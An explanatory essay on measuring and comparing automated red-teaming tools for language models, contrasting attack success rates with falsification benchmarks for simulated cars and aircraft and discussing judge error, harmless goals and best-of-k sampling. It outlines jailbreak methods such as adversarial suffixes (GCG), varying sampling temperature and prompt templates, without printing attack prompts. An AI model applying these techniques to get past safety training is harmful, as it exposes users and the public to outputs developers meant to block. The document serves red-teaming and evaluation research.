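# How to benchmark and compare automated red-teaming methods fairly

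## How automated search for failures works and how tools are compared

Automated red teaming uses software to search for inputs that make an AI system misbehave. The system is usually a large language model, and the misbehaviour is usually an answer the developer trained the model not to give. Researchers have published many tools for this, and the papers that introduce these tools rank them by how often they succeed.

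Engineers who build cars, aircraft and medical devices do a similar task, which they call falsification. Before they trust a new controller, they run it in simulation and use programs to search for inputs that make it fail. Since 2017, the developers of these programs have compared them every year in the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that analyse continuous and hybrid systems. (A hybrid system combines smooth physical motion with sudden switches, as a car does when it changes gear.) Abate, Althoff and colleagues report in *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems* that the category grew from one tool and one model in 2017 to eight tools and seven models in 2023, and that its problems are gradually becoming a standard in the falsification literature.

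Both fields publish success rates and have to decide what they can conclude from them. Language-model testers can borrow more from the engineers if the two kinds of search are similar.

### Falsification of simulated systems

A falsification tool works with a simulator, a requirement and a range of permitted inputs. The simulator takes signals that vary over time, such as the position of an accelerator pedal, and returns other signals, such as the car's speed. Most tools treat the simulator as a black box, which Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define as a system whose inner model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. The tool picks an input, runs the simulation and checks whether the output violates the requirement. An input that causes a violation is a counterexample, and one is enough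 to prove that the system can fail. If the tool finds none, further sampling can increase confidence in the system, but only formal verification, which considers every possible execution, can prove that no counterexample exists, and it is often impractical for large systems.

Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about signals over time. Its main operators are "always", "eventually" and "until", and each can be limited to a time window. One formula in the survey by Corso and colleagues requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. Another requires that two aircraft never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. A computer can check a recorded run against either formula without human judgement.

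The simplest search tries inputs at random. That works when failures are common and can become hopeless when they are rare, so most tools rely on a measure of how close each run came to failing. This measure is the robustness value. It is positive when the run satisfies the requirement and negative when the run violates it, and its size gives the margin. The calculation starts from the innermost part of the formula:

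- A basic comparison such as "speed is at most 120" scores 120 minus the speed.
- "Not" flips the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of its two parts' scores, because a run that breaks either part breaks the whole.
- "Always" takes the lowest score anywhere in its time window, and "eventually" takes the highest.

However deeply an engineer nests these operators, they produce a single robustness value for the whole run. The search is then a minimisation problem, in which the tool looks for inputs that give lower and lower values and stops at the first one below zero.

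A requirement called AT1, one of the best known in the competition, shows the arithmetic. It belongs to a model of a car with an automatic transmission. The inputs are the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325; the outputs are the speed, the engine speed and the selected gear. AT1 says that the car's speed must always stay below 120 during the first 20 seconds. Its robustness value is therefore

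ρ = 120 − (highest speed reached between 0 and 20 seconds).

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) work through two inputs in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*. They describe the throttle by seven values spaced evenly over a 50-second run and the brake by three, with smooth curves in between, so an input is a list of ten numbers. With full throttle at the first three points, none afterwards and no brake, the speed peaks at 119.6 inside the 20-second window, a near miss with a robustness value of about +0.42. The third throttle point falls at about 16.7 seconds, so the throttle is already easing off as the window closes, and the car passes 120 only afterwards. With full throttle at all seven points, the car reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds. The robustness value is about −0.21, so this input is a counterexample.

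A yes-or-no check would have given the same result for the near miss as for a car that never moved. Their robustness values are 0.42 and 120, and a search algorithm can use this difference to detect that more throttle brings the car closer to failure, then try more throttle.

The number has two weaknesses. The minima and maxima in its definition make it jagged, so methods that rely on a smooth slope fail. It also compares raw magnitudes, so when a requirement mentions both engine speed, in thousands of revolutions, and road speed, in tens or hundreds, one signal can mask the other. Several of the tools below exist largely because of these two problems.

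### Automated red teaming of language models

For language models, a benchmark supplies a list of goals, each a specific undesirable behaviour such as writing a piece of disinformation. The tool, which papers often call an attack method, turns a goal into one or more prompts. The target answers them, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a success for the attacker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines these parts formally. It defines the target as a model together with its settings, including the developer's standing instructions, how randomly the model chooses words and the maximum length of its answers. A model with different settings therefore counts as a different target for measurement. The judge may be a person, a simple text-matching rule or another language model, and its output is always 0 or 1. The attack success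 rate, or ASR, is the share of goals for which the tool succeeded according to the judge.

Some tools adjust the text of a prompt step by step using numbers from inside the target model, some have a second language model write and revise prompts, and some apply fixed templates. A recent example is the system in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a language model that takes a goal in ordinary language and writes an attack for it. It learns by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a judge model that follows a marking scheme written for that goal. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes how early automated red teams for image and video generators also treated the task as an optimisation problem and learned from feedback.

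For some years, each research group measured success in its own way. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *HarmBench* and found at least nine distinct evaluation set-ups. The sets of methods that papers compared rarely overlapped. HarmBench was an early attempt at a common framework, with 510 behaviours (400 text-only and 110 with an image) across seven subject areas, including cybercrime, copyright and misinformation. The team tested 18 methods against 33 models.

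The procedure had three steps. The tool received the behaviours and produced test cases for each. The target answered every test case with up to 512 tokens (fragments of words), always choosing the most probable next token, so that the same prompt gave the same answer. A classifier, itself a language model for most behaviours, then marked each answer. For a behaviour y, a tool g and a target f, the rate was

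ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where x₁ to x_N are the test cases and c is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. If a tool submits one test case per behaviour, the average of this quantity over all behaviours is the share of goals met.

Mazeika and colleagues set the limit of 512 tokens after finding that the length of the answers alone could change the ASR by up to 30% under the text-matching judges of earlier papers. Two papers could test the same attack on the same model and get incompatible numbers because of a difference in answer length that neither reported. Mazeika and colleagues counted an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the goal described, even if, for instance, the code it wrote did not work. This was meant to separate the strength of a model's safeguards from its general competence. Under these rules, no method worked well against every model, and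 no model resisted every method.

HarmBench's target models are now several generations old, but *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) still names it as a standardised framework, alongside JailbreakBench, which dates from the same period. Some newer work is designed to grade models rather than rank attack tools. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 requests to eight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known attack techniques, and found that unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. HarmBench's design remains the closer precedent for ranking tools.

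### The ARCH-COMP rules

The falsification category has had longer to settle its procedure. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the current rules. Participants agree on the problems, run their own tools on their own machines and submit the results, including the inputs that caused each failure. An independent program called the validator then replays those inputs if it supports the model.

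There are seven established models: the automatic transmission, an engine's fuel control, a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, a chain of five cars chasing one another, the ground-collision avoidance system of an F-16 fighter, a steam condenser and a pacemaker. Each has at least one requirement, and the transmission has ten. There are also five synthetic models, SB1 to SB5, which a program called FalBenchGen generated because there were too few test problems.

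Most models come in two versions that differ in the inputs a tool may use. In instance 1, participants choose how to describe the input signals, within given ranges, provided the choice is "reasonable" and does not use knowledge of the solution. In instance 2, the organisers fix the format, typically a signal that holds a constant value for a few seconds and then jumps to the next. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2019) report in *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report* that the participants decided to run both after debating the fixed format. It makes results easier to compare, but the objection was that it reduces some tools to their optimisation algorithm, when part of their advantage may lie in choosing a good description of the inputs.

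The choice of format can determine how effective a tool appears. Requirement AT51 says that a car must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Ψ-TaLiRo found no counterexample in ten runs of instance 1, where it joins its control points with smooth curves. In instance 2 it found one in every run, after about ten simulations on average, probably because the abrupt pedal changes there are better at provoking an early gear change.

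Because most of the tools use randomness, each one searches for a counterexample to each requirement ten times, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. The report gives the falsification rate, which is the number of those ten runs that found a counterexample, and the mean and median number of simulations in the successful runs. The tables also include uniform random sampling as a baseline.

Eight tools took part in 2026. Three of them search the simulator's input space directly:

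- Ψ-TaLiRo uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical picture of the robustness value from past samples and picks the next sample from it. It attacks all the requirements of a model together.
- ATheNA uses simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse input in order to escape dead ends. It blends the robustness value with a second score that an engineer writes by hand for each requirement.
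- ForeSee tackles the problem of mismatched units. It explores the parts of the formula as a tree and optimises the robustness of one part at a time.

Three other tools first learn a model that takes less computation to run than the simulator, then search that model. ARIsTEO fits an approximate model of the system, looks for failures in it, tests them on the real simulator, and refines the model whenever a failure does not occur there. FlexiFal trains a decision tree to predict the robustness value and examines the branches where the prediction is lowest. FalCAuN learns a finite-state machine that imitates the system and searches it using model checking, an exhaustive logical method.

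CRLFal and GLLMPro are new. CRLFal trains a reinforcement-learning agent to build the input one step at a time, rewarding each step according to how much it contributed to a violation. GLLMPro prompts a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, with the requirement, the signal names and the robustness values of earlier attempts, and the model proposes the next inputs.

On AT1 with the fixed input format, the entrants with published results did as follows.

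| Tool | Runs with a counterexample (of 10) | Mean simulations | Median simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 0 | – | – |
| ARIsTEO | 0 | – | – |
| ATheNA | 0 | – | – |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 5 | 1,131.7 | 1,226 |
| ForeSee | 8 | 472.6 | 381 |
| CRLFal | 10 | 30.7 | 24 |
| GLLMPro | 10 | 1 | 1 |

GLLMPro's row can be explained by its use of a language model, which can guess from the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed" that full throttle is a good start. For AT1, that guess is correct. A numerical optimiser has no such information before its first sample. The rest of the table shows how much the results depend on the rules. Ernst and colleagues report that in 2019 each tool had fifty runs per requirement but only 300 simulations per run. The medians imply that at least four of ForeSee's eight successes and three of Ψ-TaLiRo's five needed more than 300 simulations, so they would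 have counted as failures under the old cap. AT1 is also only one row of a long table. The tools rank differently on other rows, and the organisers declare no winner.

### How the two settings correspond

Most parts of one setting have a counterpart in the other.

| Part | Falsification | Red teaming of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Simulated physical system | AI model with its settings |
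| What the tool must bring about | Violation of a requirement in temporal logic | Goal: a behaviour described in words |
| Input | Signals over time, within set ranges | Prompts |
| Feedback to the search | Robustness value | Mostly a yes or no from a judge |
| Who decides on success | The formula, with a validator as a check | A person, a rule or a model |
| Headline figure | Falsification rate, over repeated runs | Attack success rate, over goals |
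| Usual unit of cost | Simulations | Calls to the target, tokens or money |

The correspondence is weakest in how failure is defined. Engineers have a formula, so nobody can dispute that 120.2 exceeds a limit of 120. The limit itself has no special importance (the 2019 organisers picked such values to make the problems "somewhat difficult"), but it is the same for every tool. Harm has no such formula. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the safety of a system as an ambiguous, even contested, concept, and the literature seldom defines it precisely. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the matter to the judge model. The team also gave identical outputs from one attack to eight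 automated judges and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, so a fourfold difference between two tools could come entirely from the judges.

Falsification also assumes, as Corso and colleagues state explicitly, that the system and its environment are fixed and only the input varies. This makes it possible to reuse old results. When Ψ-TaLiRo's team submitted no new results in 2026, Khandait and colleagues reprinted those of 2025, which were still valid because the problems had not changed. Testers of commercial language models can rarely reuse results this way. Mazeika and colleagues warned against using closed models as judges because such models "can change under the hood without warning" and may disappear within a year. The same can happen to a closed model used as the target, so an earlier success rate may describe a system that no longer exists. Models with downloadable weights avoid this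 problem if the tester also keeps the settings constant.

The last difference is how much information a tool gets from a failed attempt. The near miss on AT1 gives a falsification tool the distance by which it fell short, 0.42, whereas a refusal often tells a red-teaming tool only that the attempt failed. One of the methods in HarmBench is a partial exception because it minimises a numerical loss. But it needs access to the target's internal probabilities, and the loss measures how likely the model is to produce a chosen piece of text, which is at best a proxy for harm. Some judges give marks from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 10, but these resemble robustness values only superficially, because someone still has to choose the mark at which an answer counts as a success. Wan and colleagues applied two thresholds to the same set of marks out of 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when answers needed at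 least 3 and 1.3% when they needed the full 5. In temporal logic the threshold is always zero, and the formula sets it before any tool runs.

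## When a reported failure counts as a success

In falsification, a tool succeeds if it submits an input that stays within the permitted ranges, has the permitted shape and produces a simulated run with a robustness value below zero. This definition is exact, so two people with the same simulator and formula should reach the same verdict. When ARCH-COMP's organisers began checking in 2021, they found that verdicts sometimes differed, mostly for reasons that had little to do with logic.

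### How ARCH-COMP validates counterexamples

In the competition's first four years, participants sent in statistics on their success rates and the organisers published them. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year in which participants also had to send the inputs behind those statistics. The organisers were worried about mistakes; they did not suspect cheating and found no sign of it. A participant might mistype a formula when translating it into a tool's own notation, or run the simulator with different settings or a different version of MATLAB, the software behind most of the models. Numbers could lose digits when saved to a file. The tools also used four different implementations of the robustness calculation.

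After replaying an input on a reference copy of the model, the validator checks three things, which Khandait and colleagues list unchanged in 2026:

- whether the input stays within the permitted ranges;
- whether the replayed run really violates the requirement;
- whether the robustness value that the tool reported is consistent with its verdict.

These checks leave some of the definition untested. Ernst and colleagues did not check the shape of the signals because they found that check hard to automate. They also did not check the published tables against the data, because many participants had submitted only a fraction of their runs. Validation can therefore confirm that a counterexample is real, but not how many simulations the tool needed to find it. In the 2021 data, some of the tool ForeSee's results on AT1, the speed requirement, were listed with more simulations than that year's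 limit of 300. ForeSee's team attributed this to a reporting error, and the organisers could not establish the true number.

The exercise still caught several mistakes. One rejected result came from a mistyped formula and another from a copy-and-paste error. The range check revealed that a file in the shared repository gave the maximum brake value as 350 instead of 325. Some of the mistakes were in the validator, which the organisers had built inside FalStar, one of the competing tools. In earlier years, FalStar had used the wrong time and input limits for a requirement called AT6c. The validator inherited those limits and rejected other tools' correct results.

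Replayed values also seldom matched the reported ones exactly, so Ernst and colleagues allowed a margin for each requirement. For AT1 it was 1.2, or 1% of the speed limit, so the validator confirmed a reported violation if the replay gave a robustness value below +1.2. The near miss described earlier, at +0.42, satisfies the requirement because its robustness is above zero, but the validator would have confirmed it in 2021 if a tool had reported it as a counterexample. The organisers expected to refine the margins.

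### Disputed counterexamples

In some disputes, neither side had made a mistake. Khandait et al. (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025*, describe one that the 2026 report repeats. In its normal mode, the fuel-control model accepts throttle angles below 61.2 degrees, and the tool ARIsTEO found counterexamples just under that limit. The submission format limited the number of digits to keep files to a reasonable size, so the export rounded the angle to exactly 61.2. The validator correctly rejected the submitted input as out of range, although the input the participants had tested was a valid counterexample. Many failures lie at the edge of the permitted range (AT1 needs nearly full throttle), so even small rounding errors can matter.

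Another dispute concerned how to interpret the logic. The tool FalCAuN checks signals only at separate points in time, whereas the validator evaluates the finely sampled run. The two can disagree on requirement AT6b, under which a car whose engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds must stay below a speed of 50 for the first 8. To violate it, a tool has to get the car to 50 within those 8 seconds while keeping the engine below 3,000 for all 30. If the engine briefly passes 3,000 between two of FalCAuN's sampling points, FalCAuN can report a violation where the full run contains none.

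In 2021 FalCAuN reported 49 counterexamples to AT6b, and the validator confirmed none of them. *ARCH-COMP 2023* (Menghi et al., 2023) recorded ten reported and none confirmed for both AT6b and AT6c when tools could choose their own input format. These findings may still have been useful. The robustness values on the AT6 requirements averaged about 18 in 2021, and if that margin came from the engine speed, the engine had exceeded 3,000 revolutions per minute by only about 18. Ernst and colleagues remark that engineers often want to know about near misses, which indicate that a design has too little margin for error. But a near miss is not a counterexample, and a table that counted the unconfirmed reports as counterexamples would have overstated FalCAuN's success on AT6b by 49 runs.

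FalCAuN now accounts for the highest and lowest values between sampling points. According to Khandait and colleagues, this prevents the problem unless the formula has one temporal operator inside another. They still name CC4, a requirement with three nested operators, as a case the validator did not confirm.

Sometimes people overruled the validator. In 2025 it rejected several results from ARIsTEO and ATheNA on the levitating-magnet model. Khandait et al. inspected the inputs by hand, concluded that the tools' results were correct and recorded them that way. They did not have time to find the fault in the validator, whose developer had not taken part that year. In the 2026 tables, a dash replaces the validated count for these results.

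The dash is useful because it distinguishes a result that nobody could check from one that failed the check. The tables also print the reported and validated counts side by side, so readers can see any gap between them. For Part-X, an algorithm in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, the 2026 report lists ten reported counterexamples to each of two fuel-control requirements, AFC27 and AFC29, none of them confirmed. It does not explain the gap.

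### How judge errors change a success rate

A language-model benchmark usually has no counterpart to the validator. The judge gives the verdict, and often nobody checks it. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore separate the success criterion from the judge, though papers tend to merge the two. The criterion, which they call an "oracle", is the correct ruling on whether an answer counts as undesirable. If a company's usage policy defines the behaviour, this would be an expert's decision on whether the answer violates the policy. The judge only approximates that ruling. Testers want to know how often an attack meets the criterion, but they observe only how often the judge labels an attack successful.

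Simple arithmetic connects the two. Let a be the true success probability, meaning the chance that an attack on a randomly drawn goal really succeeds. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. An accepted answer is then either

- a real success that the judge recognised, with probability TPR × a; or
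- a failure that the judge mistook for a success, with probability FPR × (1 − a).

Adding the two gives

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

The formula assumes one attempt per goal and the same error rates for every goal. If the judge is perfect (TPR = 1, FPR = 0), the expected ASR equals a. A tool that never succeeds has an expected ASR equal to the judge's false positive rate.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and two tools truly succeed on 2% and 4% of goals. Their expected measured attack success rates are 6.7% and 8.4%. The better tool succeeds twice as often but appears to succeed only about a quarter more often, and nearly three-quarters of the weaker tool's apparent successes are false.

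The order of the two tools is still correct, though. When the judge has the same error rates for both, the gap between them shrinks by a factor of TPR − FPR, and the better tool stays ahead as long as the judge accepts real successes more often than failures. The ranking becomes unreliable when the error rates differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that are equally vulnerable (a = 0.5) and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. The expected ASRs are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. These figures are enough to work out the judge's error rates:

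| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real successes rejected, as a share of all answers | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Failures accepted, as a share of all answers | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Judge accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For target A, the measured ASR is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. The two error rows add up to 0.20 for both targets, so the judge is equally accurate on both. But the distortion of the ASR depends on the difference between the rows, because a wrongly accepted failure cancels out a wrongly rejected success. For target A the difference is 0.08 − 0.12, so the ASR is 0.04 too low. For target B it is 0.15 − 0.05, so the ASR is 0.10 too high. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only its judge's overall accuracy.

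There is some evidence that judges treat targets differently, although the examples in Chouldechova and colleagues date from 2024 or earlier and involve models that are now long out of date. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) noticed that Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of answering safely, which both of their judges often mistook for a harmful answer. This mistake was rare with other models. In the same paper, the choice of judge changed which of two models looked safer. A rule-based judge gave their attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

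More recent evidence comes from Wan and colleagues, who compared eight judges and got rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Whatever the true rate was, at least one judge must have been wrong by 2.9 percentage points or more. Such disagreement proves that there is error, but finding out which judge to trust requires answers whose correct verdict is known.

### Why one judge can favour one tool

Papers that compare attack methods usually apply the same judge to all of them. The comparison can still be unfair, because different methods draw different kinds of answers from a target, and the judge may assess some kinds more accurately than others.

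Some attacks add strings of nonsense characters to a request to confuse the target. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that these attacks are more likely to produce hallucinated answers, and Mei and colleagues (2024) found that common judges wrongly count such answers as successes. If the suspicion is right, an attack of this type would score higher than an equally effective one written in ordinary language. Huang and colleagues (2023) also had to filter out answers that consisted only of the special markers for an unknown word or the end of a text, because their judge accepted them.

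Judges can also miss successes. A text-matching judge gave a method called PAP a success rate of zero on every target, while the judge that Mei and colleagues proposed gave it rates of up to 0.43. A ranking based on the text-matching judge would have put PAP last however well it actually worked.

Answer length may also cause uneven errors. In HarmBench, success rates fell when targets wrote longer answers, but Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that these answers were less harmful. Extra text at the end of a harmful answer does not make it harmless, unless perhaps the model takes back what it said. They think it more likely that the judge makes different errors on longer texts. If so, HarmBench's fixed answer length makes experiments comparable in one respect but does not show that the judge is right at that length.

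Some tools use a judge of their own to guide the search. This judge may be the same program that decides the final score, or a similar one trained in the same way. The search then favours any answer the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Many attempts per goal make this worse. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 50 harmless answers. A tool that makes many attempts could score well this way without a single real success, so its final answers need to be checked by a person or program that played no part in the search.

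### Goals that are not harmful

A benchmark with badly chosen goals is flawed even if its judge is perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues (2024) had written to test 17 attack methods. The set had ten requests for each of 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of large providers, and each request was supposed to violate a policy. Yet when Chu and colleagues submitted the requests unaltered, without any attack, the targets complied with many of them. Success rates ranged from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B, and in some categories they reached 0.8 to 0.94.

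This may be because some of the requests were harmless, rather than because the models were very unsafe. One request in the "adult content" category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that answering these would not break any reasonable reading of the policies.

They made a full count only for political activities, comparing all ten requests in that category with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. Compliance would have been a clear violation in one case, borderline in seven and clearly acceptable in two. Much of the doubt came from wording, since several requests begin with "Can you" and a model may just answer that it can. When one request asked whether the model could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups, Llama 3 answered that it could and requested details,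 apparently treating this as a marketing campaign. Llama 3 refused the one request that clearly broke the policy. Chu and colleagues had reported attack success rates above 0.80 for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Given what the requests ask for, that figure is weak evidence about whether the ban works.

Harmless goals also make the differences between tools look smaller. Suppose 30 of 100 goals are harmless and the target always answers them. One tool succeeds on 10% of the other 70 goals and another on 20%. Their overall rates are 37% and 44%, so a tool that is twice as effective on those 70 goals seems only slightly better. Correcting the judge would not help, because it may already be right that the target complied.

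Success rates are hard to compare between categories because benchmark authors rarely calibrate the difficulty of their goals. A higher success rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult content requests were milder. Submitting every goal unaltered first and reading those that the target answers partly guards against this. Someone still has to decide which of those goals belong in the benchmark, which takes time and knowledge of the policy.

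### Correcting for judge error, and what it costs

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers measure the judge's performance separately for each target and, where relevant, each attack method. If the error rates differ much, testers should correct for them with methods that statisticians have long used for misclassified data. The simplest correction solves the earlier formula for a:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

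This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for target A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for target B, so the two targets no longer appear to differ.

TPR and FPR are unknown until people have labelled a sample of answers. If they label 100 real successes and 100 real failures for target B, uncertainty in the TPR and FPR estimates leaves a 95% margin of about ±9 percentage points around the corrected rate, however many more answers the judge scores. If TPR and FPR are close, the division magnifies any error. The correction can produce a negative rate when the observed ASR is lower than the estimated FPR.

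A different sampling plan gives a more precise estimate for the same labeling effort. People label 100 of the answers that the judge accepted and 100 that it rejected, and the tester calculates the share of real successes in each group. For target B, these shares would be about 75% and 12.5%. The judge accepted 60% of answers, so the true rate is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.125 × 0.40 = 0.5, with a margin of about ±6 points. This plan also works better when successes are rare, since nobody has to read thousands of failures to find 100 real successes. But the shares depend on how often the attack works, so they can't be reused for another tool or target.

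Hand-labelling 200 answers for each of the 594 combinations of HarmBench's 18 methods and 33 models would require 118,800 labels. At one minute per answer, that is about 1,980 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. Testers with smaller budgets could hand-label only the comparisons that their conclusions depend on, especially those where two tools are close. They would then have to present the remaining success rates as the judge's verdicts and avoid ranking tools by small differences between them.

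Labelling also requires a written success criterion. Without one, two careful readers can disagree about an answer without either being wrong, and the judge's "accuracy" has no clear meaning. For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues urge caution even about the judge accuracies that papers do report. HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success, which settles one class of disputes. A tester who cares only about usable code would need a different rule and different labels.

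A precise criterion is not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues note that an undesirable answer could be defined as any that contains the word "hibiscus". A computer could apply that definition without error, but the resulting success rate would have nothing to do with safety. Testers therefore have to justify their criterion as well as write it down. They also have to keep the individual answers, because they can't relabel them from the final percentages alone if someone later questions the judge.

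## What a success rate measures

Two success rates may not be comparable even if the judge makes no errors and every goal is harmful. If one tool had a single attempt at each goal and the other had fifty, their success rates measure different things.

### Estimates and estimands

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial, but the researchers want to draw a conclusion about future patients. The observed 65% is an estimate of the survival rate in the whole population, which nobody observes directly and which statisticians call the estimand.

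An attack success rate is an estimate in the same sense. If a team's tool meets 65% of its goals, that rate describes the goals the team tried and the responses the target gave. If the team then says its tool is better than a rival that met 40%, it is making a claim about goals it never tried and responses the target never gave. The ranking therefore compares two estimands, and the observed rates are only evidence about them.

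The estimands therefore have to be comparable. Nobody would accept a trial that compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise without making them comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues call this requirement conceptual coherence and distinguish it from measurement validity, the requirement that each rate measure its own estimand accurately. Judge errors and harmless goals undermine measurement validity.

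Unequal numbers of attempts don't undermine a ranking when the tool with fewer attempts scores higher. Extra attempts can never lower a tool's rate, so a tool that scores higher with one attempt than its rival does with fifty would also score higher if both had one attempt or both had fifty. The mismatch matters when the tool with more attempts scores higher, as is usual when a paper introduces a method that makes many attempts.

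The name "attack success rate" hides the mismatch, because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, whereas the share of goals met depends on how a paper combines several attempts at one goal. If pᵢ is the chance that a single attempt at goal i succeeds, and attempts are independent, the two most common estimands are

one-shot rate = average of pᵢ over all goals,

best-of-k rate = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all goals.

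Papers often call the best-of-k rate "Top-1", but they don't use the term consistently. Yu and colleagues (2024), who introduced a tool called GPTFuzzer, used "Top-1" for the success rate of the single best prompt template, applied to every goal. The two rates can differ greatly. If each of five templates works on a different fifth of the goals, the best-of-k rate is 100%, because every goal has a template that works on it, while the single best template's rate is only 20%.

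### One response against 392

The main example in Chouldechova and colleagues comes from Huang and colleagues (2023), who compared two methods on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Their method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. The other method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of characters to the request and adjusts that string step by step. Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31.

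GCG ran for 500 steps on each request, and the target then gave one response to the final version. Generation Exploitation tried 49 settings and drew eight responses under each, for 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge ruled on that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found in their own experiments that letting the judge pick would have raised the rate only modestly, so Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is close to a best-of-392 rate, while GCG's 0.31 is a one-shot rate.

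With 392 attempts, even a very weak method looks strong. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

| Chance per attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | Best of 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

None of this shows that GCG is the better method. Generation Exploitation may well be more effective, but the two published numbers cannot settle it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a closer comparison that would use 392 of the 500 strings GCG builds along the way and count a goal as met if any of them works. (The two methods would still differ in how much computation they use, which is a question of budget.)

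They also tested whether the settings made the model more vulnerable, as Huang and colleagues had concluded. Using the same 100 requests and two sizes of Llama 2, they drew 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest values of temperature, the main control on randomness. The best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature.

The two rates can behave so differently because an average doesn't show how success is spread over the goals. At higher temperatures, many requests that had often succeeded did so less often, while others that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance. These changes roughly cancel in the one-shot rate but not in the best-of-49 rate, because a request whose chance of success per attempt rises from 0% to 3% has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts. Huang and colleagues' conclusion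 therefore holds for an attacker who can try many times but mostly doesn't hold for one who tries once.

### Resampling as a baseline

If repeated attempts alone can raise a rate this much, a new attack method should beat plain repetition. To measure plain repetition, the tester sends the unmodified request as many times as they would send modified ones when using the method, under the same settings, and counts the goals met at least once. This repetition baseline is the language-model counterpart of the random baseline in falsification.

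Published studies often use a weaker baseline. In their study of 17 methods, Chu and colleagues (2024) allowed the methods about 50 attempts per goal but gave the unmodified requests one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to the smallest Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and met 83% of the goals. The best of the 17 methods had a published success rate of 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%.

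The 0.83 is not directly comparable with the 0.88 because the judge was different, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two judges to agree on most answers. The figure may also be too high, because some of the requests were harmless and 50 attempts per goal create more chances for a false positive from the judge, especially at a temperature high enough to produce rambling answers.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives some idea of how large this error can be. The study sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software it used. With one response per request, none of its three judges counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to a language model with a detailed marking scheme. One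 of the researchers read the answers and estimated about 42%, by a subjective standard. At least half of the successes in the 100% figure were therefore probably false, but the rest are still a large increase from zero.

In the same study, the best of eight attack methods reached 30% on Llama 2, while resampling reached 50% under the same judge. A reader who saw only the 30% would not learn that asking 100 times with no attack method could do better. The attack methods had between one and 25 responses per goal, though, so they may still have been more effective per attempt.

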